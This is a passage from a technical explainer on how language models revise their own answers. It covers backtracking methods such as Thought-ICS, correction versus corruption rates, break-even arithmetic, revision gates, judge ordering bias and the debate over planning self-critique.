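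The procedure also turned some right answers into wrong ones, because some solutions had reached the right answer despite a wrong step. The rates at which this happened are rough, since most come from only 45 initially right answers per puzzle, but they matter for a strong solver. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the object-tracking puzzle, backtracking would raise a solver with 50 percent accuracy to 68.6 percent, but lower one with 99 percent accuracy to 92.8 percent.

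They also simulated critics that found the mistake less reliably. For most puzzles, the correction rate overtook the corruption rate once the critic was right 60 to 70 percent of the time. None of the models they tested reached that level overall. When von Recum and colleagues repeated the test, OpenAI's o3 located between 64.3 and 92.0 percent of the mistakes, depending on the puzzle, so the claim that models cannot find errors is out of date for puzzles like these.

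### Making the same error again

A solver that went wrong at step 4 may do so again when it retries. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with small models they had trained on planning puzzles. At each step the model had to recognise whether its position was new or already visited. A program checked every step, so the researchers knew that everything before the error was right.

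The researchers collected 767 failures in which the model had confused new and old positions. When restarted from just before the error, the models completed 16.5 percent of the puzzles. Success rose to 44.5 percent when the researchers also revealed whether the position was new or old. Supplying the whole corrected step raised it only slightly further, to 45.4 percent. The models could often finish the puzzle once they had help with that one decision.

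Li and colleagues then examined wrong answers that two 2026 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave to graduate-level science questions and to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra located the errors and wrote a minimal repair for each. For errors that the models tended to repeat in separate tests, restarting just before the error produced the right answer 6.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent when restarting with the repaired step. The repair helped much more on the science questions, where the rate rose from 17 to 41 percent for Qwen and from 5 to 27 percent for DeepSeek, though these figures come from only 41 and 22 errors, respectively. On the expert questions, the models usually made other errors after the repair.

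These rates are low partly because the researchers chose problems the models had already failed. GPT-6 Astra could also mark several errors in one solution, so some of the retained parts probably contained earlier errors. Still, correctly locating an error is not enough to solve problems near the limit of the solver's ability.

The information a solver keeps about its failed attempt may also matter. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, point out that a solver can repeat the same mistake if the pipeline deletes the failed work completely. Adding a short note with the reason for the failure and a summary of the abandoned steps improved the results of small models they had trained on 4 × 4 Sudoku. In the word-count experiments described earlier, by contrast, deleting old drafts helped some models stop repeating themselves. Replacing the full failed text with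 a short note might combine the advantages of both, but neither study compared all three options.

### How Thought-ICS works

Tyen and colleagues supplied the restart point from gold labels. In February 2026, researchers at Meta and Columbia University presented a system in which the solver's own model chooses it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, call it Thought-ICS, for Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts. It works like this:

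1. The model writes one reasoning step and ends it with a marker. The program adds the step to the prompt and asks for the next, until the model gives an answer.
2. A verifier judges whether the answer is right. The verifier is either an oracle or the same model. If it accepts the answer, the loop ends.
3. If the verifier rejects the answer, the model receives its numbered steps and names the first wrong one. If it finds none, the loop ends.
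4. The program discards the named step and everything after it.
5. The model continues from the remaining steps, again one at a time. It doesn't receive its own explanation of the error.
6. The new answer goes back to the verifier. The loop ends if it reaches a set number of rounds.

The loop can therefore end because the verifier accepts the answer, because verification and localization disagree, or because it runs out of rounds.

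In one example, the model had to calculate how fast particles must travel for two thirds of them to reach a detector before decaying. It made a conceptual error in step 6 and got the wrong answer, but it first identified step 10 as the mistake. Restarting from there produced the same wrong answer. The model then identified step 6, went back to step 5 and solved the problem. Repeated rounds can therefore make up for restarting too late, as long as the verifier keeps rejecting the wrong answer.

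Writing one step at a time gives the model clear boundaries to refer to. In tests of eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, restarts removed the first error in roughly 60 to 80 percent of cases when the model wrote in separate steps, compared with 30 to 45 percent when it wrote continuous reasoning and had to quote the faulty passage. Three stronger models judged where the first error was, but all three agreed on the exact step only 51 percent of the time. A restart that removed the error was two to four times as likely to lead to a right answer, although the average difference was only about five percentage points per restart.

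### Results with an oracle

Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points over ordinary chain of thought when an oracle verified its answers. The oracle showed whether an answer was wrong but not where the error was. On AIME competition problems, the largest model's accuracy rose from 24 to 70 percent.

Some of that gain comes from telling the model when to stop. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, rose from 20 to 63 percent on science questions with four options, but only from 7 to 12 percent on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999. Problems that needed more than one correction went through 8.5 rounds on average, enough to try all four options. Writing one step at a time also contributed to the gain, raising accuracy by 6.5 points on average before any correction.

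Another example from the paper shows how hard it is to tell a correction from a lucky new attempt. In a table tennis tournament, everyone plays everyone else once, there are twice as many right-handed as left-handed players, and the left-handers win 40 percent more games than the right-handers. The model has to find the number of games. It first tries 8 left-handers and gets 276. It then marks its equations in step 1 as the error and starts again, but writes the same equations, tries 3 left-handers and gets 36, which is correct. The equations were right both times, and the first answer fails because 8 left-handers would have to win 161 games when they can win at most 156, which the model never checks. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work through resampling rather than self-correction.

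### Results when the model checks itself

Without the oracle, the same model has to decide whether its answer is right. With one check per round, Thought-ICS had a correction rate of 6.2 percent and a corruption rate of 10.9 percent. Samanta and colleagues also tried nine checks per round. When a revision required only one of the nine to find the answer wrong, the correction rate rose to 8.1 percent and the corruption rate to 21.4 percent. When it required all nine, the correction rate fell to 3.5 percent and the corruption rate to 6.0 percent. The corruption rate was higher than the correction rate under every rule.

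The damage depended on how the loop ended:

| How the loop ended | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepted its answer | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| The model rejected its answer but found no wrong step | 2.0% | 51.3% |
| The loop reached the limit on rounds | 5.4% | 77.4% |

Samanta and colleagues therefore added a safeguard that returns the first answer unless the model accepts its latest one. They chose this rule after seeing the rates above, apparently on the same benchmarks, so gold labels influenced its design even though the finished loop doesn't use them.

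The next table averages the published accuracy scores across the eight models and six benchmarks, weighting each equally. Besides Self-Refine, it includes Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions about its solution, answers them separately and then revises.

| Method, without an oracle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 45.6% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 46.3% |
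| Self-Refine | 46.6% |
| One step at a time, before any correction | 52.2% |
| Thought-ICS without the safeguard | 51.5% |
| Thought-ICS with the safeguard | 53.5% |

Thought-ICS with the safeguard scores 7.9 points above ordinary chain of thought, but 6.6 of those points come from writing one step at a time. The correction loop adds only 1.3 points with the safeguard and lowers the score by 0.7 without it. The large gains with an oracle show what backtracking could achieve with a reliable verifier, but these models were not reliable verifiers.

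### Choosing among branches with tree search

Tree search also explores alternative steps, but it usually compares them before the solution is finished. In methods such as Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, the solver writes several possible next steps, and the same model or a separate one scores them. The search then continues from the steps with the best scores. In the trip problem, the solver might write 750, 650 and 750 as versions of step 4. If the scores are right, the search continues from 750 and doesn't have to go back to fix step 4.

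Thought-ICS follows a single path to the end and goes back only after the verifier rejects the answer. It can therefore use later steps as evidence when judging an earlier one, such as a total that doesn't add up, whereas a tree search has to score a step before seeing where it leads. But a tree search can compare alternatives side by side and drop a step that is correct but unpromising, which a critic that looks only for errors would leave in place.

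The number of branches also grows quickly. With three options at each of ten steps, a search that kept every branch would produce more than 88,000 partial solutions. A tree search therefore has to discard most of them early, and if it relies on the model's own scores, it can discard the right path for the same reasons that a critic raises a false alarm. Samanta and colleagues regard tree search and backtracking as complementary, since a tree search could produce a better first solution for a backtracking loop to check.

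## Over-correction, and when to revise or stop

A loop that always restarts from the right step can still lower accuracy if it also revises correct answers. Whether revision raises accuracy depends on how often it fixes wrong answers, how often it makes correct answers wrong, and how many of each the solver produces.

### Corrections against corruptions

Suppose a solver gets a share p of N problems right, so it has pN right answers and (1 − p)N wrong ones. Revision turns a share c of the wrong answers right (the correction rate) and a share γ of the right answers wrong (the corruption rate). It therefore adds c(1 − p)N right answers and removes γpN. Dividing by N gives

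change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pγ

Reitich calls this an accounting identity because it only counts answers and assumes nothing about the model. The change is positive when

c > γ × p/(1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of right answers for each wrong one. It is 3 for a solver with 75 percent accuracy and 19 for one with 95 percent, so the second solver needs a correction rate more than six times as high to offset the same corruption rate. If revision spoils 5 percent of right answers, the break-even points are:

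| Initial accuracy | Right answers per wrong one | Correction rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5% |
| 75% | 3 | 15% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |
| 99% | 99 | Impossible |

At 95 percent accuracy, no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3 percent.

In Reitich's arithmetic experiment, Llama 3.2 and Mistral saw each other's solutions. Llama changed 114 right answers to wrong ones. It had started with only 81 wrong answers, so its accuracy would have fallen even if it had fixed all of them. If Llama had started at Mistral's accuracy of 34.6 percent, and had fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates, it would have gained about 16 points. Mistral gained a lot from seeing Llama's solutions, partly because it had more errors to fix and partly because both its rates were much better. It is therefore hard to judge a critic by a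 change in accuracy without knowing the starting accuracy and both rates.

Many papers publish only the accuracy before and after revision, which may not be enough to work out how many right answers the model spoiled and how many wrong ones it fixed. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4's score on 200 grade-school maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after it revised its own answers. Reitich points out that the model must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers, but could have fixed between none and all nine of its wrong ones. In the oracle version, which never revised right answers, the score rose from 191 to 195, so the model fixed exactly four.

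Rates measured on one set of problems may also not apply to another. Reitich's arithmetic problems ranged over five levels of nesting (calculations inside other calculations). He estimated Mistral's rates on some problems and used them to predict its accuracy on others. When the new set contained only one level, predictions from a single overall pair of rates were off by 7.1 points on average. Using separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points. A developer who measures rates on easy problems and then deploys the loop on hard ones could therefore be wrong about whether it raises or lowers accuracy.

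### What happens over many rounds

If c and γ stay the same from round to round, the accuracy after one more round is

p(t+1) = (1 − γ)p(t) + c(1 − p(t))

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the repaired ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that accuracy then tends to

p* = c/(c + γ)

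whatever the starting accuracy. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to p* by 1 − c − γ. With c = 0.20 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 80 percent and the distance shrinks by a quarter each round:

| Round | Solver starting at 60% | Solver starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| 10 | 78.9% | 80.6% |

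The break-even condition for one round rearranges to p < c/(c + γ). So under constant rates, a solver that loses accuracy in the first round can't recover by continuing. Loops with an oracle look so good because the oracle prevents the revision of right answers, which makes γ zero and the limit 100 percent, even if the solver fixes very few errors per round.

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight benchmarks. In each round, the solver received the question again with only its latest answer. Predictions based on the rates measured in one round closely matched the accuracy over five. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, both rates stayed nearly constant. When they artificially set its starting accuracy at levels from 0 to 100 percent, it ended at the same accuracy each time. For any single question, this is nearly inevitable because every round applies the same procedure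 to only the latest answer. Loops that keep old drafts and critiques in the prompt don't meet this condition.

Even without such a history, the assumption of constant rates can fail because some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose a solver has 40 wrong answers, of which 20 have a 40 percent chance of repair in each round and 20 have no chance. The first round fixes 8 of the 40, a correction rate of 20 percent. The second fixes about 5 of the remaining 32, or 15 percent, and the third about 11 percent. A forecast based on the first round's rate would therefore be too optimistic, even before counting corruptions.

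Models differ in how soon they stop improving. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, DeepSeek stopped after one round, with 20 percent of its errors corrected, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through round three and corrected 68 and 61 percent of theirs. Calculation slips made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 percent of DeepSeek's. The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer errors, but that a larger share of them are in setting up the problem, which rereading rarely fixes. If so, a better solver has a lower c as well as a higher p, and both reduce the benefit of revision.

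The corruption rate can also change as a model keeps revising. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models wrote free-form answers, their early changes were often right, but later ones were mostly wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the models tended to keep a wrong option once they had chosen it.

### How often revision does harm

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, from September 2026, measured both rates for 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K has grade-school maths problems, and Corr2Cause has questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Each model revised its own answers once with no outside information. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

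Two results on BoolQ show the break-even condition at work. The initial accuracies and break-even points are calculated from the published counts.

| BoolQ | Llama-3.1-70B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 89.3% | 85.8% |
| Correction rate | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| Corruption rate | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Correction rate needed | 45.6% | 8.6% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.1 points | +1.7 points |

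Llama fixed a much larger share of its errors and still lost accuracy, because it also changed more of its right answers.

The largest gain on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4 to 43.0 percent with 381 corrections and 44 corruptions, calls for more caution. In one of Reitich's experiments, another Llama model solved 71.8 percent of the same problems on its first attempt. The 17.4 percent may reflect how Llama-3.1-8B's first answers were obtained, for example by asking for a final number without written reasoning. If so, revision partly gave the model a chance to do work that the first prompt had discouraged.

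### Why solvers abandon right answers

The wording of the request affects both rates. The same study gave 11 models five revision prompts on BoolQ, with identical first answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, while more forceful instructions to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. Prompts that urged the models to keep their answers also did worse on average than the neutral one, so discouraging changes isn't a simple fix.

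*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,340 college-level questions in materials science, gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. Five models that don't write out long reasoning by default, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, answered the text-only questions, looked for problems in their answers and then revised them. Revision worsened 342 answers and improved 233, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points in accuracy. The published accuracies imply that the models corrupted about 10 percent of their correct answers and fixed about 14 percent of their wrong ones. They needed to fix about 20 percent to break even.

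The causes of the 342 failures were:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The model found a problem that did not exist | 69.6% |
| Unnecessary changes to rounding or precision | 8.7% |
| New calculation errors | 6.9% |
| Confusion about the science | 6.0% |
| Invented constraints | 5.4% |
| Errors in extracting the final answer | 3.3% |

So most of the losses began when the critic faulted correct work and the solver acted on that criticism. A critic that never made this mistake would have prevented most of them, even if the solver had been no better at revising.

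Review also often missed real errors. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, 56.1 percent came back unchanged, and another 28.1 percent became a different wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. This pattern is expected from the identity, because easy questions provide more right answers to spoil and fewer errors to fix.

Extra material in the prompt can also do damage. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own Python programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the prompt also included material from Mistral meant to help, it broke 100. The experiment included no failing programs, so it doesn't show how many the model might have repaired with the same material.

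### Asking for a verdict first

One way to reduce needless changes is to make the old answer the default. Some of the 29-model study's maths experiments prompted the model to act as a verifier and output either a "keep" verdict or a "change" verdict with a corrected answer. The prompt allowed "change" only if the model could identify a definite contradiction.

With OLMo-3-7B, the verdict prompt prevented both harmful and helpful revisions. The model gave 869 explicit "keep" verdicts, and the program treated another 432 responses as "keep" by default. The pipeline made a second call on each of 1,319 problems and got the same answers back, with 533 correct before and after. Llama-3.1-8B chose "change" 731 times under a similar prompt, so the format doesn't guarantee that a model will rarely revise.

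In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng independently derive the same break-even rule. They also report that a prompt asking the model to verify before revising turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The prompt mostly prevented harm, since the model ended up about where it would have been without revision. Among the newer models they tested, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 improved with revision and GPT-5 got worse.

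### Revising only doubtful answers

A gate is a rule that decides, from the first answer alone, whether to ask for a revision. The gates in the 29-model study used signals such as the model's confidence and whether its answer had the expected format. Their results ranged widely:

| Accuracy, percent | Keep the first answer | Always revise | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
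| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate kept useful revisions and blocked harmful ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the gain came from revising, and the gate added 0.6 points. In the last two rows, the gate lost much or all of a large gain. A fair test therefore has to compare the gate with both always revising and never revising.

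Gates also saved a median of 56.5 percent of revision tokens on BoolQ and 30 percent on GSM8K, but only 2 percent on Corr2Cause. However, fitting a gate requires problems with gold labels. The study treats its gate results as exploratory, because it could not confirm for every model that the gate's training and test problems were separate.

A simpler rule, taken directly from the accounting identity, is to estimate p, c and γ for a type of problem and revise only if (1 − p)c − pγ is positive. Reitich tried this on Llama with Mistral's solutions. The rule predicted a loss at every level of nesting, so no solutions were revised. This avoided an average loss of 20.1 points on new problems, but didn't improve on the original solutions.

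A gate should measure whether intervening would help, which is not quite the same as doubt about the answer. A solver may be unsure of an answer that it cannot improve, or a critic may be right that a run is failing but interrupt it at a point where that doesn't help. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied this with agents that shop online, use simulated apps and do household tasks in a text game. They took 1,864 recorded runs, intervened at every step before the last with four kinds of help, including a critic's feedback, and let the agents continue, which produced about 82,000 new outcomes.

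On the app tasks, intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered its score by up to 0.14 on average for one model and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The signals that best identified failing runs differed from those that best showed where help would work. Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to predict the benefit of intervening at each step, and set its threshold to limit the share of successful runs it would disturb. The monitor improved on the unassisted agents in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. It can work without labels only after someone has rerun many tasks and scored the results to produce its training data.

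### Accepting a revision only if it wins

A pipeline can instead generate the revision, compare it with the original and keep the better one. This uses more information than a gate does, because the comparison includes the new answer. It also takes more compute, since the pipeline always generates the revision and then runs the judge.

Reitich tested the comparison step on 1,319 grade-school problems. Llama 3.2 wrote two solutions to each, and Qwen 2.5 chose between them. Accuracy rose from 71.8 to 74.0 percent, with a corruption rate of 1.6 percent and a correction rate of about 12 percent. The second solution was a fresh attempt, not a revision, so a loop that revises its solutions might do better or worse.

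The low corruption rate may partly reflect the judge's tendency to choose the first solution listed. In a second test, with four solutions to each of 200 problems, the judge picked the original answer 79 percent of the time when it was listed first. After Reitich shuffled the order, the judge still picked the first solution listed 67.5 percent of the time, but picked the original only 28 percent. The corruption rate rose from about 2 to 8 percent, and the correction rate rose from about 26 to 35 percent.

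So listing the old answer first favors it, whether or not it is the better answer. When the alternatives differed but none improved on the original, shuffling lowered accuracy from 71.6 to 59.3 percent. When the original was wrong and a right alternative was available, shuffling raised accuracy from 46.4 to 64.3 percent. A developer could run the comparison in both orders and accept the revision only if it wins both times, which requires another call.

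A comparison also can't help if the judge doesn't recognise the better answer. *The Self-Verification Cliff* had models choose among eight of their own answers to 86 competition maths problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7 percent of the problems but chose a right one on only 41.9 percent.

### Repeating until the critic is satisfied

Many loops simply continue until the critic finds no fault. This sounds strict, but it gives a wrong answer a new chance to pass in every round. Suppose the critic misses 30 percent of wrong answers, and the solver keeps producing wrong answers to a hard problem. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes within three rounds is

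1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 percent

The loop stops the first time the critic passes an answer, so a single missed error is enough to let a wrong answer through. The chance of this is 83 percent after five rounds and 97 percent after ten.

*Odds Law* (2026) shows that a critic's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β/α, where β is the share of right answers the critic passes and α is the share of wrong answers it passes. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, the odds triple. On problems where the solver is right 60 percent of the time, about 82 percent of accepted answers are then right. On problems where it is right only 10 percent of the time, 25 percent are. Repeating the loop makes it more likely that the critic eventually accepts an answer, but doesn't raise that 25 percent.

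*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI (2026)* separates checking the same answer several times, which can reduce the error rate, from drawing new answers until one passes, which is a form of search. A pipeline can require several independent checks to pass before it accepts an answer, but then it needs more attempts. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analyse this trade-off between accepted errors and the cost of retrying. For the critic above, the figures are:

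| Checks that must all pass | Accepted answers right, solver at 60% | Average attempts | Accepted answers right, solver at 10% | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 1.5 | 25% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 93% | 1.9 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 3 | 98% | 2.2 | 75% | 10.3 |

These figures depend on independence, which is hard to get when one model does all the checking. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then check the answers. On average, the models passed 71.0 percent of their own wrong answers. Every model was also more likely to pass its own errors than other models' errors, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

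Jin and colleagues let the models revise and recheck their answers for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, between 67 and 96 percent of initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted, and only 1.5 to 5.9 percent became right. Most of the wrong answers that ever passed did so at the first check, and later rounds added 9 to 15 percentage points. When the model solved the question again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the same or a compatible error 79 percent of the time, so this didn't provide an independent check either.

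A critic with a fixed blind spot produces a different pattern from the one in the 66 percent calculation. If the solver resubmits the same answer, a critic that rejected it once will probably reject it again. But if the solver keeps changing the answer, it may eventually make an error the critic can't detect. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models this by dividing errors into detectable and blind ones. Repeated correction removes the detectable errors, while the blind ones remain and can increase.

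More specific checks can help. Jin and colleagues' check finds a rival answer, identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the two, and has a fresh copy of the model look for that detail without knowing either answer. The check keeps its approval of the original answer only if the evidence supports it. Its rate of passing wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best alternative that judged without seeing the proposed answer, but it needs several extra model calls.

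### Capping the rounds

A limit on rounds gives a wrong answer fewer chances to pass, and it also stops the critic from reporting false errors once it has found the obvious real ones. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) found that a second review raised the number of real errors found per item from 2.64 to 3.03, but raised the number of false ones from 5.23 to 8.47. In one case, only one of the second review's seven new complaints was genuine, so a solver that acted on all of them would have made six unnecessary changes.

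Late approval is also weaker evidence than early approval, because the problems that reach later rounds tend to be harder. Suppose the solver is right 60 percent of the time on half of the problems and 10 percent of the time on the other half, with the same critic as before. About 62 percent of the answers accepted in the first round are right, compared with about 44 percent in the third and about 32 percent in the fifth. Users can't see this difference if the pipeline treats all accepted answers alike.

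A cap on rounds ends some runs just before a useful correction. With the constant rates in the earlier table, the solver that starts at 60 percent gets only a quarter of its eventual gain from the first round, so a cap of one would lose the rest. For the solver that starts at 90 percent, the best cap is zero. Smarter stopping rules have drawbacks too. An adaptive one that Liu and Meng tested lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

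The pipeline also needs a rule for what to return when it reaches the cap. The latest answer is often a poor choice, which is why the safeguard in Thought-ICS returns the first one. *CyberCorrect* (2026) has a judge that can roll back to an earlier answer, and reports 41 percent less over-correction on a set of 440 tasks built for the purpose. Rolling back can restore a wrong answer as well as a right one, so when errors would have serious consequences, the pipeline should report that the critic never approved the answer.

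## What happens to accuracy when no answers are supplied

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether language models could improve their own answers. Several papers, including those on Self-Refine and Reflexion, reported gains from having a model review its work. Huang and colleagues then ran similar loops without gold labels and found that accuracy usually fell. Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. Later experiments have found clear gains without labels on some tasks, mostly those where the model can check an answer by following explicit rules.

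### How an oracle turned a loss into a gain

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems. It answered 191 correctly at first and 183 after one round of revision. When an oracle let it revise only its wrong answers, without helping with the mathematics, it got 195 right.

Without the oracle, a second round lowered the score further, to 178. If GPT-4 fixed four wrong answers over those two rounds, as it did with the oracle, it must have changed 17 right answers to wrong ones, or about 9 percent of those it initially got right.

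The effect was larger on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each. GPT-3.5 started at 75.8 percent. With the oracle it reached 89.7 percent, and without it the score fell to 38.1 percent after one round and 41.8 after two. Even the oracle result is only slightly better than guessing. Choosing at random among the remaining four options, with two tries and an oracle to confirm a right answer, would fix half of the wrong answers on average and reach 87.9 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer can push it towards one of them.

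The losses were much smaller for some models. GPT-4-Turbo, also tested on 200 GSM8K problems, lost a net one to seven of its 183 right answers after one round, depending on how the prompt asked for feedback. None of the four models gained from review on any benchmark, but the experiments don't show that review always does serious harm.

Oracles can still produce such gains. In 2026, Thought-ICS, described earlier, gained 20 to 40 points with an oracle, but its correction loop added only 1.3 points on average without one.

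### Comparisons with a weak first attempt

Revision can also seem more effective than it is because the first answer was unnecessarily bad. Kamoi and colleagues, who surveyed research up to May 2024, found this problem in several well-known papers. One method for making answers less harmful compared its revisions with first answers from a model that had not been told to avoid harm. Some of Self-Refine's prompts for the first answer contained worked examples with wrong labels, while its revision prompts were appropriate for the task. Other methods let the model search the web when revising but not when writing the first answer.

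Huang and colleagues tested Self-Refine on one of its own tasks, which requires writing a text that contains a list of given words. With Self-Refine's own prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. They then wrote a more informative first prompt, and the model scored 81.8 percent with a single call. Revising these answers lowered the score to 75.1 percent and took seven calls.

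Kamoi and colleagues separate three claims that papers had often mixed up. A model might improve its best first answer unaided, it might do so with outside information, or the whole correction process might beat other methods. Each claim needs a different experiment. Only the third, for example, requires a comparison with methods that use similar amounts of compute, and that comparison doesn't have to start from a strong first answer.

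Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence for the first claim on general tasks, only on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If a user asks for politicians born in New York, for instance, the model can check each name separately. They concluded that the main obstacle was producing reliable feedback, since models given such feedback could usually improve their answers.

Their checklist also covers negative results. Researchers should test the critic with a strong prompt before reporting that self-correction fails, but many early studies used very simple ones. A later dispute about planning shows why this matters.

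### Answers the model can check

In June 2026, Stav and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks, chosen partly because they expected revision to help on them. One was Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The solver has to make each of several variables true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Suppose the conditions are:

- A or B is true
- B is false or C is true
- A and C are not both true

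If the solver answers that A and B are true and C is false, checking the conditions in order shows that the second one fails. Making B false fixes it without breaking the others. With many variables, finding an answer can take a very long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the conditions and shows which condition failed.

The other benchmarks included BBEH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and revised it once, without tools or labels.

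| Accuracy before → after revision, percent | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
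| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except on Humanity's Last Exam, where it is Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

Every model improved substantially on SAT except Gemini Pro, which had almost no errors to fix and fixed them all. Revision rarely changed a correct SAT answer to a wrong one, even for the weaker models. On the multiple-choice sets, only four of the ten changes were statistically significant gains, and two models lost a little accuracy on BBEH.

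Stav and colleagues tested the idea again on the many smaller tasks that make up BBEH. They had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate how easy each task's answers are to verify. The average gain from revision was larger on tasks with more verifiable answers (rank correlation 0.65) and on tasks that need more reasoning (0.54). Revision tended to do nothing or cause harm on tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film.

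The ratings came from models and may reflect those models' preferences. The procedures also differed, since the models revised their SAT answers directly but wrote a separate critique first on BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the difference between the benchmarks could therefore come from the critique, which gives a model another chance to invent a problem. Comparing both procedures on all the benchmarks would show whether it does.

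The remaining three benchmarks were word games, which often have several reasonable moves, and revision usually helped a little. The clearest failure was Claude Haiku 4.5 in Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Developers don't need gold labels to notice that a critic is changing nearly every answer instead of selecting the ones that need changing.

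### The dispute over planning

Planning puzzles have produced both the best-known negative results and some of the largest gains. In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time from one arrangement to another. To pick up a block from the table, the hand must be empty and the block must have nothing on top of it. A plan is a list of moves, which a program can check exactly.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and criticise them for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single plan, 55 with its own criticism and 88 with feedback from an exact checker. Valmeekam and colleagues present this as a failure of self-critique, although GPT-4 solved 15 more problems with it than with a single plan. They point out that this gain may simply reflect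 the additional attempts.

The critic passed 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong. This count makes it look more lenient than it was, because the loop stopped as soon as the critic passed a plan, and wrong plans it had rejected in earlier rounds are not included. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 Blocksworld plans, it passed 18.6 percent of the wrong ones and rejected 15.5 percent of the right ones.

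GPT-4 was a much worse critic on other puzzles. In graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 valid solutions, and the loop lowered the number of puzzles solved from 16 to 2 out of 100. In Mystery Blocksworld, where the moves have misleading names, it rejected 100 of 103 valid plans, and the score fell from 4 to 0. The loop discarded the correct answers that the critic rejected, and if the critic had accepted nothing after 15 rounds, the loop ended with a later and usually worse attempt.

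Two years later, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much better results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They used models available in October 2024 and allowed up to ten revisions.

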